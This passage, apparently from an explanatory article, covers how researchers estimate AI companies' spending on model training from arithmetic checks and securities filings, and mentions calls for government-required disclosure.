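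Checking the arithmetic can catch a false number of hours for the final run, but it can't show what a company spent before that run. Denain and Wu got their best data on this earlier spending from the documents MiniMax and Z.ai filed when they listed their shares, where false statements can bring legal penalties. In March 2026 they wrote that stock-market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic might allow more such estimates. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects where companies are most secretive, and suggest that governments consider requiring disclosure.
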